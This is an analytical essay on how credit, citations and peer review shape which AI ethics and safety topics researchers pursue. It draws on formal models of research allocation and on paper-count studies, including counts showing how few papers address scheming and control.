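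Each model's conclusion depends on something the other leaves out. The chemists need no audience beyond the people who award the prize, and in Olszewski's model, researchers can never make one another's work redundant.

A race for one recognisable solution is close to Kitcher's case. If several teams are trying to prove the same theorem about neural networks, another team lowers each existing team's chance of being first. A fast-growing AI topic in which almost every new paper cites the earlier ones is closer to Olszewski's case. A second benchmark for flattery in chatbots will probably cite the first, compare results with it and help establish flattery as a research topic.

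A large topic doesn't automatically bring more citations per paper, however, because it also contains more papers to cite. Suppose every new paper cites 30 earlier ones on its topic, and 1,000 new papers appear in a year. The existing papers receive an average of 30 new citations each if there are 1,000 of them, but only 3 each if there are 10,000. An author therefore benefits when the topic grows after publication. Olszewski's assumption that citations rise with a topic's popularity fits best when a topic is still growing or when papers on popular topics have longer reference lists. He left the length of those lists as a question for future research.

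Herding may therefore end when growth slows and the latest arrivals find that few people cite them. But a doctoral project takes several years, and a student who joins near the peak can't easily leave. Newcomers may also be rivals for credit even while a topic is growing. If chatbot developers adopt only one benchmark for flattery, the fifth one published may make the first better known and earn its own creators little credit.

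Olszewski considered several ways of counting citations that would reduce herding:

- Evaluators could divide a paper's citations by the average for its topic. This would remove the advantage of a popular topic in his model, but they would have to agree on what the topics are. Many papers belong to more than one, and very narrow topics may contain too few papers for a comparison.
- They could divide each citation by the number of references in the paper that makes it. That also works in the basic model, though less well if papers on unpopular topics fill up their reference lists with work from other areas.
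- They could give more weight to citations that arrive years later, which reflect current fashion less. Waiting too long would weaken the incentive to do research at all, and a committee hiring someone with a two-year-old doctorate has few late citations to count.

### What if the winner is wrong?

Kitcher assumed that everyone can tell whether a proposed answer is correct. The case for the priority rule needs a similar assumption, because if the first team's result is false, that team hasn't supplied everything society needs. Romero argues that this is a serious gap in the argument. Referees don't normally repeat an experiment, so a team can collect the credit before anyone knows whether the result holds up.

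He cites a large psychology project, which found that about 39% of published findings replicated. He also cites scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen, who tried to repeat the experiments in 53 "landmark" cancer papers and succeeded with only 11%. The papers whose results failed to replicate had received roughly as many citations as the others.

Romero argues that researchers have little reason to check their own work more carefully before publishing, because checking takes time and resources and brings little extra credit. A second experiment by the same team may also repeat the same mistake, he adds. Other teams might check the finding before building on it, but the rule gives them little reason to do so, since confirming it would only make them second, and failing to confirm it would leave them with a negative result that is hard to interpret and publish.

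Romero illustrates this with a 2011 paper in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported evidence of extrasensory perception. Another group repeated the study in three laboratories and found no such effect. The journal that had published Bem's paper rejected theirs because it didn't accept direct replications. It later published a different failed replication, which also combined the results of earlier attempts.

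Even if this objection is right, credit may still spread researchers efficiently over new projects, as Romero himself allows. He also thinks it was reasonable to assume that findings were sound in the case of historical discoveries in physics and mathematics. But checking old results is also useful, and credit draws researchers away from it. Repeating a computer experiment in AI can cost much less than repeating a cancer experiment, so more people could afford to do it, but they would still receive little credit for coming second.

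### More effort in the wrong places

In *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science*, Zollman modelled scientists' choices in economic terms. He concluded that the desire for credit may make scientists put more effort into science, but may also divide that effort badly between competing programmes.

The benefit of attracting more researchers can outweigh the harm of dividing them badly. In the earlier example, suppose the prize attracts 20 extra chemists, making 120 in total. They settle with 103 on the better method, which is still too many, and 17 on the other. Their chance of finding the structure is nevertheless 0.610, higher than the 0.588 that the original 100 could achieve with a perfect split. These figures come from Kitcher's formulas, not Zollman's.

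Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on where it comes from. If the 20 chemists would otherwise have been developing a vaccine, society may have lost more than it gained. Universities could also try to keep the motivation but divide researchers better among methods, for example by giving more credit for success on a neglected method. They would need to know which methods were neglected, but they wouldn't have to persuade anyone to stop wanting recognition.

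### Projects that open a field

Mandler (2011), in *Maximizing the value of science*, shows that scientists can herd even if none of them cares about credit and no two do the same project. In his model, each scientist chooses the project with the highest expected value. Projects that continue a successful line of work are more likely to succeed than ones that open a new field, so everyone continues the existing work. But a new field that succeeds gives other scientists a series of good projects, and one that fails can be abandoned. Each scientist ignores this benefit to others when choosing a project.

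Suppose ten scientists choose projects one after another, and each project in an existing field is worth 1. In a new field, every project will be worth either 4 or −4, with equal chances, and the first project reveals which. The first project has an expected value of 0, so a scientist who looks only at the value of their own work stays in the existing field, and the ten projects are worth 10 in total. If the first scientist tries the new field instead, the other nine will produce 36 if it is good. If it is bad, they can stay in the existing field and produce 9. The expected total is 22.5.

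Mandler gives a real example from physics. By the late 1960s, many particle physicists had given up on quantum field theory in favour of the fashionable "bootstrap model", but a relatively isolated group in the Soviet Union kept working on a theory of gauge fields, which later became part of the standard model of particle physics. Mandler concludes that it can sometimes help if scientists know less about what their colleagues are doing. Secrecy can also help, because someone who opens a new field in private can do several of the good follow-up projects before anyone else learns about them.

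One isolated group's success is weak evidence that isolation is good, since other isolated groups may have spent the same years on failed theories that few people remember. Isolation can also lead researchers to repeat mistakes that others have already discovered.

Mandler finds that citations sometimes help with the problem he describes, because someone who opens a field gets credit from the people who follow. But a new field attracts followers only if its first results are good enough to compete with existing work, and scientists seeking citations may judge that too unlikely. Under other assumptions, the hope of founding a field is so attractive that scientists start too many. This may be relevant to Foster and colleagues' finding that prizewinners in biomedicine and chemistry studied new chemicals unusually often.

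Mandler's result also complicates advice to ignore status and do useful work. A researcher who counts only the direct benefits of each project will undervalue work that makes other projects possible. The student's fraud study might directly help few claimants but give other researchers a way to get records from government agencies. A full estimate of its impact would include what those researchers then achieve.

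### Judging the value of a topic in advance

All these models assume that researchers know a good deal about their options. Kitcher's chemists know each method's chance of success for any number of people working on it. Olszewski's researchers know how valuable their own paper on each topic would be. In practice, researchers are often unsure whether a topic matters at all.

Kitcher replies that he has idealised the rough judgements scientists already make. They have some sense that too many people are using one method, or that another has no hope without more support. He compares this to how philosophers commonly assign exact probabilities to theories, when real scientists have only an impression of which theory is better supported.

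That reply is reasonable if small mistakes have small effects, but they don't in the illustration with 100 chemists. Suppose the chemists believe that method 2 has a 0.25 chance of working given unlimited labour, when the true chance is 0.3. A chemist who switched to it alone would expect a 0.50% chance of the prize, slightly less than the 0.52% from staying. So nobody switches, and the community's chance of success falls from 0.552 to 0.519. A planner with the same mistaken belief would still put 28 chemists on method 2 and get almost all the benefit of the best split.

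The value of a topic is even harder to know than the promise of a method. Kitcher's two methods answer the same question, so success with either brings the same benefit and the same prize. But AI researchers often choose between questions whose answers would help different people and impress different colleagues. Suppose discoveries on two topics are equally useful and equally likely, but one brings three times as much credit. Even if competition works as smoothly as in Kitcher's most favourable case, about 75% of researchers will choose the topic that brings more credit, although an equal split would be best. Kitcher recognised that dividing researchers between fields is a separate problem from dividing them within one, and he left the problem of dividing them between fields unsolved.

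## Which topics do AI ethics and safety researchers crowd into, and which do they leave?

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly study problems they can investigate by testing a model. They publish much less on what happens to people once a company or government uses the model. Safety research, at least when defined narrowly, has also grown much faster than ethics research. These findings come from studies that count papers by topic, and the counts depend heavily on which papers each study includes and how it sorts them.

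### The growth of safety research

*Whose Safety?* gives the most detailed count. It covers 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences are on machine learning, AI or language processing, and three are on ethics and society. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability or other. Safety here means work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Another version of the model then removed papers in which ethics or safety was a side issue, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

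The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking ethics that year. Most of the rise came after 2023, when there were 160 safety papers. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed between 5% and 7% because the conferences also grew.

To test the sorting, the researchers gave samples to a second language model from a different family. In the first stage, which decided whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety, the two models agreed on 98% of papers. In the second stage they agreed on 85%, but most papers pass that stage, so much of the agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. One of the researchers reviewed the 34 second-stage disagreements and sided with the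 original model in 29. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes they shared are still in the count.

Errors of this size can't explain a rise from 34 papers to 1,282, but a change in vocabulary might explain part of it. A researcher who called a method for steering a chatbot's output "controlled generation" in 2020 might call it "alignment" in 2025. If safety has become a more attractive label, some of the growth is relabelling, and titles and abstracts can't show how much.

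### The crowded topics

In each field, a few topics account for most of the papers. The table, drawn from *Whose Safety?*, shows each field's three largest topics and some of its smallest.

| Safety topic | Papers | Ethics topic | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | Privacy | 949 |
| Red-teaming | 422 | Fairness in allocating resources | 883 |
| Alignment training | 398 | Stereotypes and social bias | 690 |
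| Scheming and deception | 14 | Labour and data work | 58 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 11 | Environmental and societal impact | 33 |
| Control | 2 | Surveillance and policing | 27 |
| Biological risk | 1 | Public-sector AI | 25 |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, red-teamers attack a model to find its failures, and alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Only two papers are about control, the attempt to keep a system from doing harm even if its goals are bad.

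Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, although the number of papers rose from about six to about eight. Hardly anyone left the topic, but the field grew quickly and almost none of the newcomers took it up.

*Whose Safety?* counts 28 papers on scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk, and concludes that only 1.3% of safety research is about catastrophic risk. This is probably too low. Each paper counts under one main topic, so the 28 exclude red-teaming papers that test whether a chatbot will help make a weapon. They also exclude 113 papers on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that may become more capable than they are. The count also leaves out preprints, workshops, industry reports and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which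 probably include many tests of dangerous capabilities.

About 94% of safety papers use automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers. Ethics papers more often include a study of people (10.5%, against 1.1% of safety papers) or draw on systems in use (4.8%, against 0.8%). Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts.

Research on race appears mostly at the ethics conferences, which published 139 of the 254 papers that focus on it but only 2.5% of all the papers in the study. The four large machine-learning and AI conferences published 3,307 ethics and safety papers, of which 30 focus on race. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race at all, partly because the study's definitions place most work on social bias in ethics. Those definitions don't explain where researchers published, though. Race has more than twice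 as many papers as labour, the environment and public-sector AI combined, so it is far from the least studied subject. The more likely problem is that an engineer who follows only the machine-learning conferences will see very little of this work.

### Six per cent or twelve?

For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched titles and abstracts for keywords at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences. They found over 2,000 safety papers in 2025, or about 12% of papers, which is almost twice the share in *Whose Safety?*. In 2022 they found about 600, or 9%.

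Most of the difference comes from the definition of safety. Their keywords include "fairness", "toxic" and "hate", which would put a paper on biased hiring software under safety. In *Whose Safety?*, the ethics and safety papers at the seven conferences outside ethics together total 2,091 for 2025, or 10.6%.

The two studies reach similar totals from different sets of papers. Privacy, the largest ethics topic in one study, isn't among the other's keywords. Chalkidis and Søgaard also count work on factual accuracy, and they leave out AAAI, a large general AI conference. Some of their keywords have technical meanings. In machine learning, "risk" often means a model's average error. Chalkidis and Søgaard had too many papers to check by hand, and say that they care more about general trends than precise numbers.

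The definition also changes how fast safety seems to be growing. Its share rose by about a third in three years under the broad definition, but more than quadrupled in two years under the narrow one, from 1.5% in 2023 to 6.4% in 2025.

Roytburg and Miller found the two fields almost equal in size over roughly the same period, with 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed them. *Whose Safety?* compared its own labels with theirs on the 4,317 papers in both studies. It agreed with 81% of their ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels, mainly because Roytburg and Miller count robustness and other general reliability work as safety. Researchers largely agree on what AI ethics is, but any figure for the size of AI safety should come with the definition used.

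### Risks from everyday use

Chalkidis and Søgaard found that false information and discrimination or hate speech were the most studied risks at the technical conferences. Malicious use and harmful content, such as violent or sexual material, came next, with far fewer papers. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, only 10 were about effects on users' thinking or mental health. They found no papers on deskilling, the loss of skills through reliance on AI, and only two on addiction to it.

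These counts depend on words such as "deskill" and "dependence", so they would miss a study of students who learn less with a chatbot if it used other terms. The evidence that Chalkidis and Søgaard give for taking deskilling seriously also comes from outside the conferences they searched, including a survey of more than 300 knowledge workers, published at a conference on human–computer interaction, and a study of doctors performing colonoscopies, published in a *Lancet* journal. People are studying deskilling, but few of them publish where the developers of language models do.

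Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for a wider gap between research on models and research on their use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from six American universities and five companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They used a keyword search and then a language model to identify 1,178 of these papers as safety and reliability research, and they report no human check of the classifications.

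Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, most of it done before a system's release. The researchers then searched all the papers for areas where they thought mistakes would have serious consequences. In the table, a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
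| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these areas account for about 6% of the universities' papers on generative AI and 4% of the companies'. The keywords make some of the gaps look larger than they are. A paper counts as medical only if its title or abstract contains "hospital", "health insurance" or "clinician", so a study of chatbots that give patients bad advice could easily be missed. But only 26% of the medical papers, about 16, were safety research. The sample also covers just eleven institutions, and much medical research happens elsewhere.

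### Fewer social scientists

Research on AI's effects on society increasingly comes from teams made up only of computer scientists. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, analysed 101,919 technical papers posted to a public preprint repository between 2014 and 2024. They trained a classifier on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise ethical or social concerns, and inferred each author's discipline from that author's earlier publications.

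Teams with a social scientist or humanities scholar, but nobody from the natural sciences or medicine, wrote 25.7% of the sentences about social concerns in 2014 and 3.8% in 2024. The share from teams of computer scientists alone rose from 49.0% to 71.2%. Teams that included social scientists were still much more likely to build a paper around a social question (35% compared with 8%), but their share of all papers shrank.

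The classifier labeled about 94% of test sentences correctly, so its errors probably matter less than other problems. The researchers' software failed to extract the abstract from 86% of the papers, so they relied mainly on introductions and conclusions. Some people who combine social science with computing may count as computer scientists. A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean less work. If the total amount of writing on social concerns grew tenfold over the decade, these teams would have written about 50% more of it in 2024 than in 2014.

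Markus and colleagues found no sign that computer scientists avoid particular social topics. In the three topics they examined closely (gender and race, translation, and medical imaging), teams of computer scientists wrote most of the strongly relevant papers. The change may affect how researchers study a topic more than which topics they choose. A team with nobody trained in interviewing will probably study unfair benefit decisions with a data set, even if it could learn more by talking to the people who lost their payments.

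### When is a gap a mistake?

A shortage of papers on a topic is a mistake only if some researchers would do more good by moving to it. Suppose one fault in AI systems injures 1,000 people a year, another injures 100, and each gets ten papers a year. Suppose also that ten more papers on the first fault would prevent 1% of its injuries, sparing 10 people, while ten more on the second would prevent 20%, sparing 20. The extra papers would then do more good on the second fault, even though the first injures ten times as many people. Paper counts don't show how much another paper on a topic would achieve.

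Some topics have few papers because progress on them is hard. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers favour harms they can identify in a piece of text or an image. Violence can be identified in a single image, but detecting deskilling requires following users over many conversations. This difficulty is a good reason to expect fewer papers per year of work, but a weaker reason to avoid a topic, because a difficult question that nobody has tried may still have an easy part.

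Counting papers is also a poor way to measure effort. Bo and colleagues heard an estimate that field studies take ten times as much effort as other papers. If that were true of every paper that draws on a system in use, the 4.8% of ethics papers that do so would represent about a third of the field's effort, while the 0.8% of safety papers would still represent only about 7%.

Other work never reaches a journal or conference. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderating and filtering what chatbots produce, although companies use such filters widely and must have people building and testing them. Work on biological weapons may go unpublished because the details could help someone make one, though Chalkidis and Søgaard found growing attention to chemical, biological and nuclear threats in the documents that companies publish about their models. Unpublished work can make a product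 safer, but outsiders can't check it or apply it to another company's system. A topic can therefore have plenty of people working on it and still need public research.

The counts make both of the student's projects look neglected, but they are too broad to settle the choice between them. Public-sector AI and ways of contesting automated decisions, the topics closest to the fraud study, together account for 95 of the 4,226 ethics papers in *Whose Safety?*. Strauss and colleagues found only about 22 papers on flattery, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking combined, which is the relevant count for the benchmark. Their sample ends in March 2025, and a few months of rapid publication could have made it out of date. The student would learn more by searching for studies of the same question and asking their authors what they plan to do next.

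### Comparing papers with recorded harm

Independent records of harm could show whether researchers are working on the right problems. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that AI developers and researchers describe with harms recorded in the news. Discrimination and toxic content make up over 44% of the risks that developers list, but 27% of recorded harms. Social, economic and environmental damage makes up 18% of the risks that researchers list, but 4% of recorded harms.

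Fairness and discrimination account for 1,778 of the 6,408 ethics and safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, or 28%, close to their 27% share of recorded harms. This similarity would show that the field has the right number of people working on fairness only if every recorded harm were equally serious and every paper equally useful.

The comparison is even less informative about interpretability. Lack of transparency accounts for less than 1% of recorded harms, while interpretability accounts for 12% of the papers. But interpretability is mainly a method, which researchers hope to use against bias, deception and other failures. A journalist would report the biased decision without listing the network's lack of transparency as a separate harm.

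News reports are also more likely to cover harm that happens to an identifiable person on a particular day, such as when a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a named politician. If wages in an occupation fall by 1% a year because of AI, there may never be an incident to report, which could explain much of the low figure for social and economic damage. A record of past events also provides little information about disasters that haven't happened. And if research prevents a certain kind of failure, the record will contain few examples of it, and the research will look unnecessary.

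AI harms often go unrecorded. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites totals from Stanford's AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It calls such figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only in serious cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. That is more than the AI Index's three totals combined, although the two sources may cover different years and define an incident differently. A topic can therefore seem more harmful than others because someone has looked for cases.

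How researchers select incidents can exclude whole areas from a study. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) uses the 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database that its researchers could link to 47 AI vendors. The database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers. Selecting incidents by vendor suits a study of vendors' policies, but it would leave out people wrongly accused by fraud-detection software that a government agency wrote itself.

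Lists of possible risks avoid some of these problems because they can include harms that haven't occurred yet. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Repository collects over 700 risks from 65 documents and sorts them into seven domains, such as privacy, misinformation and the failures of AI systems. As *Regulating AI* (2026) notes, many of the risks belong to several domains, so each domain's share depends on how the compilers assign them. The list also comes from published research on AI risks, so it probably omits dangers that researchers have overlooked.

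The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which affect society as a whole. On a rough reading of the counts in *Whose Safety?*, red-teaming addresses the first group, and interpretability and alignment training mostly address the second. Systemic risks get far less attention. Misinformation, labour and the environment, which that study classes as ethics topics, together account for 278 papers, about 4% of the two fields' output. This grouping doesn't imply that each kind of risk should get a third of the research. Judging whether research is misallocated would require knowing how likely and how severe each risk is, and what further research could do about it. Surveys that ask experts to rank priorities are meant to provide some of this information.

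## How does peer review reward some topics over others?

Peer review can steer researchers towards a topic even if referees have no view on which topics matter. If one kind of result is easier to publish than another, researchers who need publications have a reason to pick topics that yield it. The clearest example comes from AI security, where some researchers look for ways to attack AI systems and others try to defend them.

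### Attacks and defences

An attack paper might show that stickers on a road sign make a driverless car misread it, or that an outsider can find out whether a patient's records were in a medical model's training data. A defence paper offers a way to prevent or limit such attacks. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted by hand the works cited in 16 review articles on AI security or privacy, leaving out duplicates and works that were not mainly about either attacks or defences. Of the remaining 1,162 papers, 644 were about attacks and 518 about defences, or 1.24 attack papers for each defence paper.

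Zhang also looked at 21 other surveys and could calculate a ratio of attacks to defences for 15 of them. The average was 2.15, but averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites five attacks per defence and another of the same size cites five defences per attack, their ratios average 2.6 even though the combined totals are equal. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, a ratio of 1.68.

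The figure of 1.24 also depends on which review articles happened to exist. One of the 16, on attacking models without seeing inside them, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on mathematical guarantees of robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. With duplicates included, the 16 articles cite 1.40 attack papers per defence paper. This ratio falls to 1.10 without the first article and rises to 1.92 without the second. Still, 11 of the 16 cite more attack papers than defence papers, so the direction of the imbalance doesn't depend on a single article.

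The ratio varies a lot with where the papers appeared:

| Venue | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| All security venues | 2.10 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| All AI venues | 1.12 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| AAAI | 0.71 |

The four general AI and machine-learning conferences at the bottom of the table published slightly more defences than attacks. Two other computer-vision conferences published 10 and 17 attacks for every defence, though these ratios probably rest on only one or two defence papers each. Zhang takes the differences as a sign that the customs of each research community matter, as well as the technical difficulty of the work.

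These counts include only published papers that reviewers of the literature chose to cite, so they don't show that referees prefer attacks. If a conference receives 300 attack papers and 100 defence papers and accepts a quarter of each, it will publish three times as many attack papers without any bias. To detect a preference, researchers would have to compare acceptance rates for attack and defence papers of similar quality. They could do this at ICLR, which makes its rejected submissions public, but the imbalance is much greater at security conferences.

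### Why attacks are easier to prove

Zhang's explanation is that attack papers and defence papers have to prove different kinds of claim. To show that a chatbot's safeguards can fail, a researcher needs only one method that works on one model. Referees expect a defence to work on many models and data sets, and against attackers who know about it and adapt, without making the system much slower or less useful.

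Suppose a defence has an independent 90% chance of withstanding each of ten attacks. A team that wants to show the defence works has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of seeing it withstand all ten. A team that wants to break it has a 65% chance of finding at least one attack that works. The attackers are almost twice as likely to get the result they want, even though both teams run the same tests on the same system.

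Attackers can also choose favourable conditions. Some attacks reconstruct training data from the updates that a model sends during training, and they often work best when each update is based on a single example, which is unusual in practice. Each new model also gives attackers a new target. The release of the GPT models led to a surge of papers on detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data. According to one of the review articles in Zhang's sample, many of these papers had weak or flawed tests.

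Zhang adds that researchers often treat a new vulnerability as an insight into how a system works, and a defence as a temporary repair. Defences can also cost more to develop than attacks. A university laboratory can steal a neural network's design by measuring a chip's electrical activity with fairly ordinary equipment, but preventing this may require redesigning the chip. Companies can afford such work but have little reason to publish it, so the literature may undercount defences already in use.

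The doctoral student's flattery benchmark has some of the same advantages as an attack. It only needs to show that chatbots agree with users who are wrong. Someone proposing a fix would have to show that it works across many kinds of conversation and doesn't make the chatbot contradict users who are right.

### Does a young field need attacks first?

Defending a system requires knowing how it fails, so a new field might reasonably produce more attacks than defences. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people feared. Zhang accepts this for some areas, and doesn't ask for equal numbers or for fewer attack papers. But in areas such as membership inference, where researchers have spent years cataloguing attacks, Zhang thinks another attack is probably worth less than a better defence.

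Zhang also argues that the imbalance does not belong to an early stage, because the gap widened between 2017 and 2022 instead of narrowing as the field matured. This is weak evidence, because Zhang measures the gap in papers per year. If a field grows from 10 attack papers and 8 defence papers a year to 100 and 80, the gap grows from 2 papers to 20 while the ratio stays the same. A growing field also keeps opening new areas, and each may need attacks before defences. A better test would track the ratio within each area as it ages. The gap narrowed after 2022, but this is no more informative, since review articles take years to catch up with recent papers.

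Another objection is that the field already has plenty of defences and organisations fail to adopt them, perhaps because they cost too much or make models less accurate. If so, more defence papers would do little good. Zhang partly agrees and would also like more credit for engineering and maintenance. The sample leaves out much of AI safety, including alignment and governance, so it can't show whether the same imbalance exists there.

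### Fieldwork and novelty

Referees' expectations also affect researchers who want to use AI to help people in need. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 26 researchers, held between March and August 2025, about building AI systems with charities, hospitals and public agencies. One interviewee said that a doctoral student on such a project may spend months on engineering, on top of the research that students are supposed to do, "with no clear roadmap to getting a paper", while the student's peers can publish three papers a year.

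When another interviewee began their career, no suitable venue existed for applied work, so they had to "smuggle" it into papers about new methods. Referees gave the application little weight, so this researcher put a lot of effort into technical improvements that "really were not that useful". One of the study's own authors had added trivial theorems about computational complexity to satisfy traditionally minded referees. A third researcher said that if they had worried only about novelty, the partner organisation might never have used their methods.

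These accounts describe wasted work as well as abandoned topics. The student with the fraud study might be able to publish it at a machine-learning conference by adding a new algorithm for finding wrongly flagged claimants. Developing the algorithm would leave less time for interviewing the claimants, and the agency might never use it.

The interviews can't show how common this is. Majumdar and colleagues recruited people who had already published work on social impact, so the sample leaves out anyone who gave up before publishing. Researchers with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk. The referees' position is also reasonable, because a conference on machine-learning methods exists to spread new methods, and a project that applies a familiar one may help its users a great deal without teaching other researchers much. Applied researchers need somewhere else to publish that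 carries similar prestige. Some options now exist, such as AAAI's track for social impact and the applied data science track at KDD, a data-mining conference. It is unclear whether hiring committees value those papers as highly.

### Comparisons with the best model

Referees in some areas also expect authors to compare their results with the leading models. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards, which rank language models by their benchmark scores or by users' votes. All three who worked on language processing said that referees expect comparisons with the state of the art. The two who studied how people interact with computers reported no such pressure, and neither did the two who worked on systems and privacy, where referees care more about theoretical guarantees.

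This expectation is reasonable when a paper claims to improve on existing methods, because a gain over a weak model may disappear with a better one. But it makes such work more expensive, and one interviewee said referees sometimes ask why a university team didn't use larger models that it couldn't afford. The expectation can also favour topics that already have a leaderboard, since authors can show progress on them with a score that referees recognise.

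The effect on topics may sometimes be the opposite. One language researcher looked for small areas where the leading models did badly, instead of competing on benchmarks where they already scored well. The study had only eight participants, recruited through one university's department and their contacts, so it can suggest that fields differ but not by how much.

### Making a result look important

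ICLR describes refereeing as judging correctness and significance. Correctness is mostly objective, though checking it can take a huge amount of work. Significance is "entirely subjective" and depends on a research community's taste, which leaves authors room to make a result seem more significant than it is.

Greenberg (2022) coined the term "importance hacking" for getting a result that competent referees wouldn't think worth publishing, then describing it so that they misjudge its value. In p-hacking, by contrast, researchers use dubious statistics to produce an apparent effect, which will probably disappear if someone repeats the study. An importance-hacked result will hold up, but it doesn't mean what the paper suggests.

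Here is an invented abstract from AI ethics:

> AI hiring tools discriminate against older workers. We identify *temporal credential decay*, a new form of bias in which language models undervalue experienced candidates. Across 40,000 CVs, the effect is highly significant (p < 0.001) and appears in every model we discuss. Our findings have urgent implications for millions of job-seekers.

Suppose the researchers asked six chatbots to score 20,000 pairs of made-up CVs out of 100. The CVs in each pair were identical except for the graduation date, and the older candidates scored 0.4 points less on average in three of the chatbots. The abstract then illustrates all four of Greenberg's types:

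- Hacking conclusions means implying that a study found something more interesting than it did. The researchers tested chatbots on invented CVs, but the abstract is about hiring tools and workers. They don't know whether any employer uses these chatbots in this way.
- Hacking novelty means making a familiar result look new. "Temporal credential decay" is age discrimination under another name.
- Hacking usefulness means presenting a negligible result as a practical one. With so many CVs, even a difference of 0.4 points can be highly significant in the statistical sense.
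- Hacking beauty means leaving out whatever spoils the story. The three chatbots that showed no consistent difference are in an appendix.

Usefulness is harder to judge than this list suggests. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a cut-off that 10% of younger candidates pass would let through about 9.3% of older ones. Among a million older applicants, about 7,000 would lose an interview. This small difference would matter if large employers used these chatbots to reject people automatically, so the paper's real fault is that it doesn't establish whether they do.

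Nobody seems to have measured how common importance hacking is in AI research. The closest evidence is a survey of psychologists reported in *Is Tackling “Importance Hacking” the Next Frontier in Improving Psychology Research?* by Transparent Replications, a project that Greenberg helped to start. On average, respondents guessed that more than a quarter of recent papers in the top five psychology journals reported real findings but got in through importance hacking, and that only 41% made a real contribution. More than 2,500 people were invited, but only 103 answered this question, and those who worry about the problem may have been more likely to reply. The survey also records opinions about psychology, where customs differ from those in AI research.

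In the same survey, 86% of respondents said they would reject a paper for exaggerated claims that the authors wouldn't correct. Importance hacking therefore works mainly when referees don't notice it. The project's staff often noticed it only after rebuilding a study from scratch, which referees don't do.

Importance hacking probably affects topics unequally, because it is easier to make a result seem important when referees already worry about its subject. A small result from a toy game will attract more interest if the authors call it evidence of deception by AI. Safetywashing, in which researchers present gains in general capability as gains in safety, is similar. Greenberg expects importance hacking to increase as journals clamp down on p-hacking, if the pressure to publish stays the same.

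### When authors and referees adapt to each other

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how authors learn what referees reward and how referees adjust to what authors send them. In this model, authors choose a style of research for the referees, whereas in Olszewski's model they choose topics for their future readers.

Each author does either acceptance-oriented research, which they plan around what referees are likely to reward, or exploratory research, which may contribute more but is less certain to win recognition. Each review is either careful or superficial, where a superficial review relies on cheap signs of quality such as polish and familiar experiments. Let x be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented research and y the share of reviews that are superficial. Acceptance-oriented work pays better when

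α + βy > 0

and superficial reviewing pays better when

γ + κx > 0

Here α is the advantage of acceptance-oriented work when every review is careful, and β is how much that advantage grows as superficial reviews replace careful ones. The parameter γ is the advantage of superficial reviewing when every author is exploratory, and κ is how much that advantage grows as acceptance-oriented authors replace exploratory ones. It could grow, for example, because acceptance-oriented authors submit more papers, which leaves referees less time for each.

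In an invented example, α = −0.2, β = 0.5, γ = −0.3 and κ = 0.6. The values of α and β could arise if an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author, and the effort of writing it subtracts 0.2 for exploratory work and 0.1 for acceptance-oriented work. Careful referees accept 60% of exploratory papers and 30% of the others, while superficial referees accept 30% and 50%. With careful referees, acceptance-oriented work saves 0.1 in effort but lowers the expected reward by 0.3, so α is −0.2. With superficial referees, it saves 0.1 in effort and raises the expected reward by 0.2. The total gain of 0.3 equals α + β, so β is 0.5.

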